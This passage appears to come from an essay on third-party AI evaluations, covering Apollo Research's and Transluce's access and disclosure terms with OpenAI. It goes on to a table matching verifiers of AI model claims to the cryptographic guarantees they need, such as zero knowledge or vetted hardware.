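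Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, has a similar right to explain the limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

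Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. More access would make the assessments more informative, but it would also make OpenAI rely more on the assessors' discretion.

### Choosing a guarantee

Whether honest-verifier privacy is enough depends mainly on who picks the challenges. If the verifier sees many runs of the protocol, the prover has to count what it reveals across all of them. If the secret will matter for decades, its secrecy should not depend on a computational problem staying hard. Proofs about large training runs still take too much computation, so some of the guarantees in the table are available only for smaller claims, such as a score or a single answer. For larger claims, a designer has to rely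 on vetted hardware or contracts.

| Verifier | Does it pick the challenges? | Does it see many runs? | What would a leak cost? | Guarantee needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client checking work on its own data with a public model | Yes | Perhaps | Nothing, since the prover has no secrets | Soundness only |
| Reader of a published proof | No, a hash function does | Yes, and so does everyone else | The witness, for as long as it is sensitive | Honest-verifier zero knowledge, with new masks for each proof |
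| Evaluator working on the prover's premises | Partly, if the prover approves requests | Yes, for weeks or months | Trade secrets | Contracts and on-site records; honest-verifier zero knowledge for any proof transcript it takes away |
| Auditor or data trust working on its own machines | Yes | Yes, over repeated audits | Weights or private training data | Full zero knowledge or jointly drawn challenges, and a limit on questions |
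| Several auditors of the same model | Each picks its own | Yes, if they pool their records | More than any one auditor could reveal | Zero knowledge for their combined view; one public draw for replay checks |
| Rival state | Yes | Yes, and it may keep every record | Theft of the model, which nobody can undo | Full zero knowledge with statistical secrecy, or checks on hardware that both sides have vetted |
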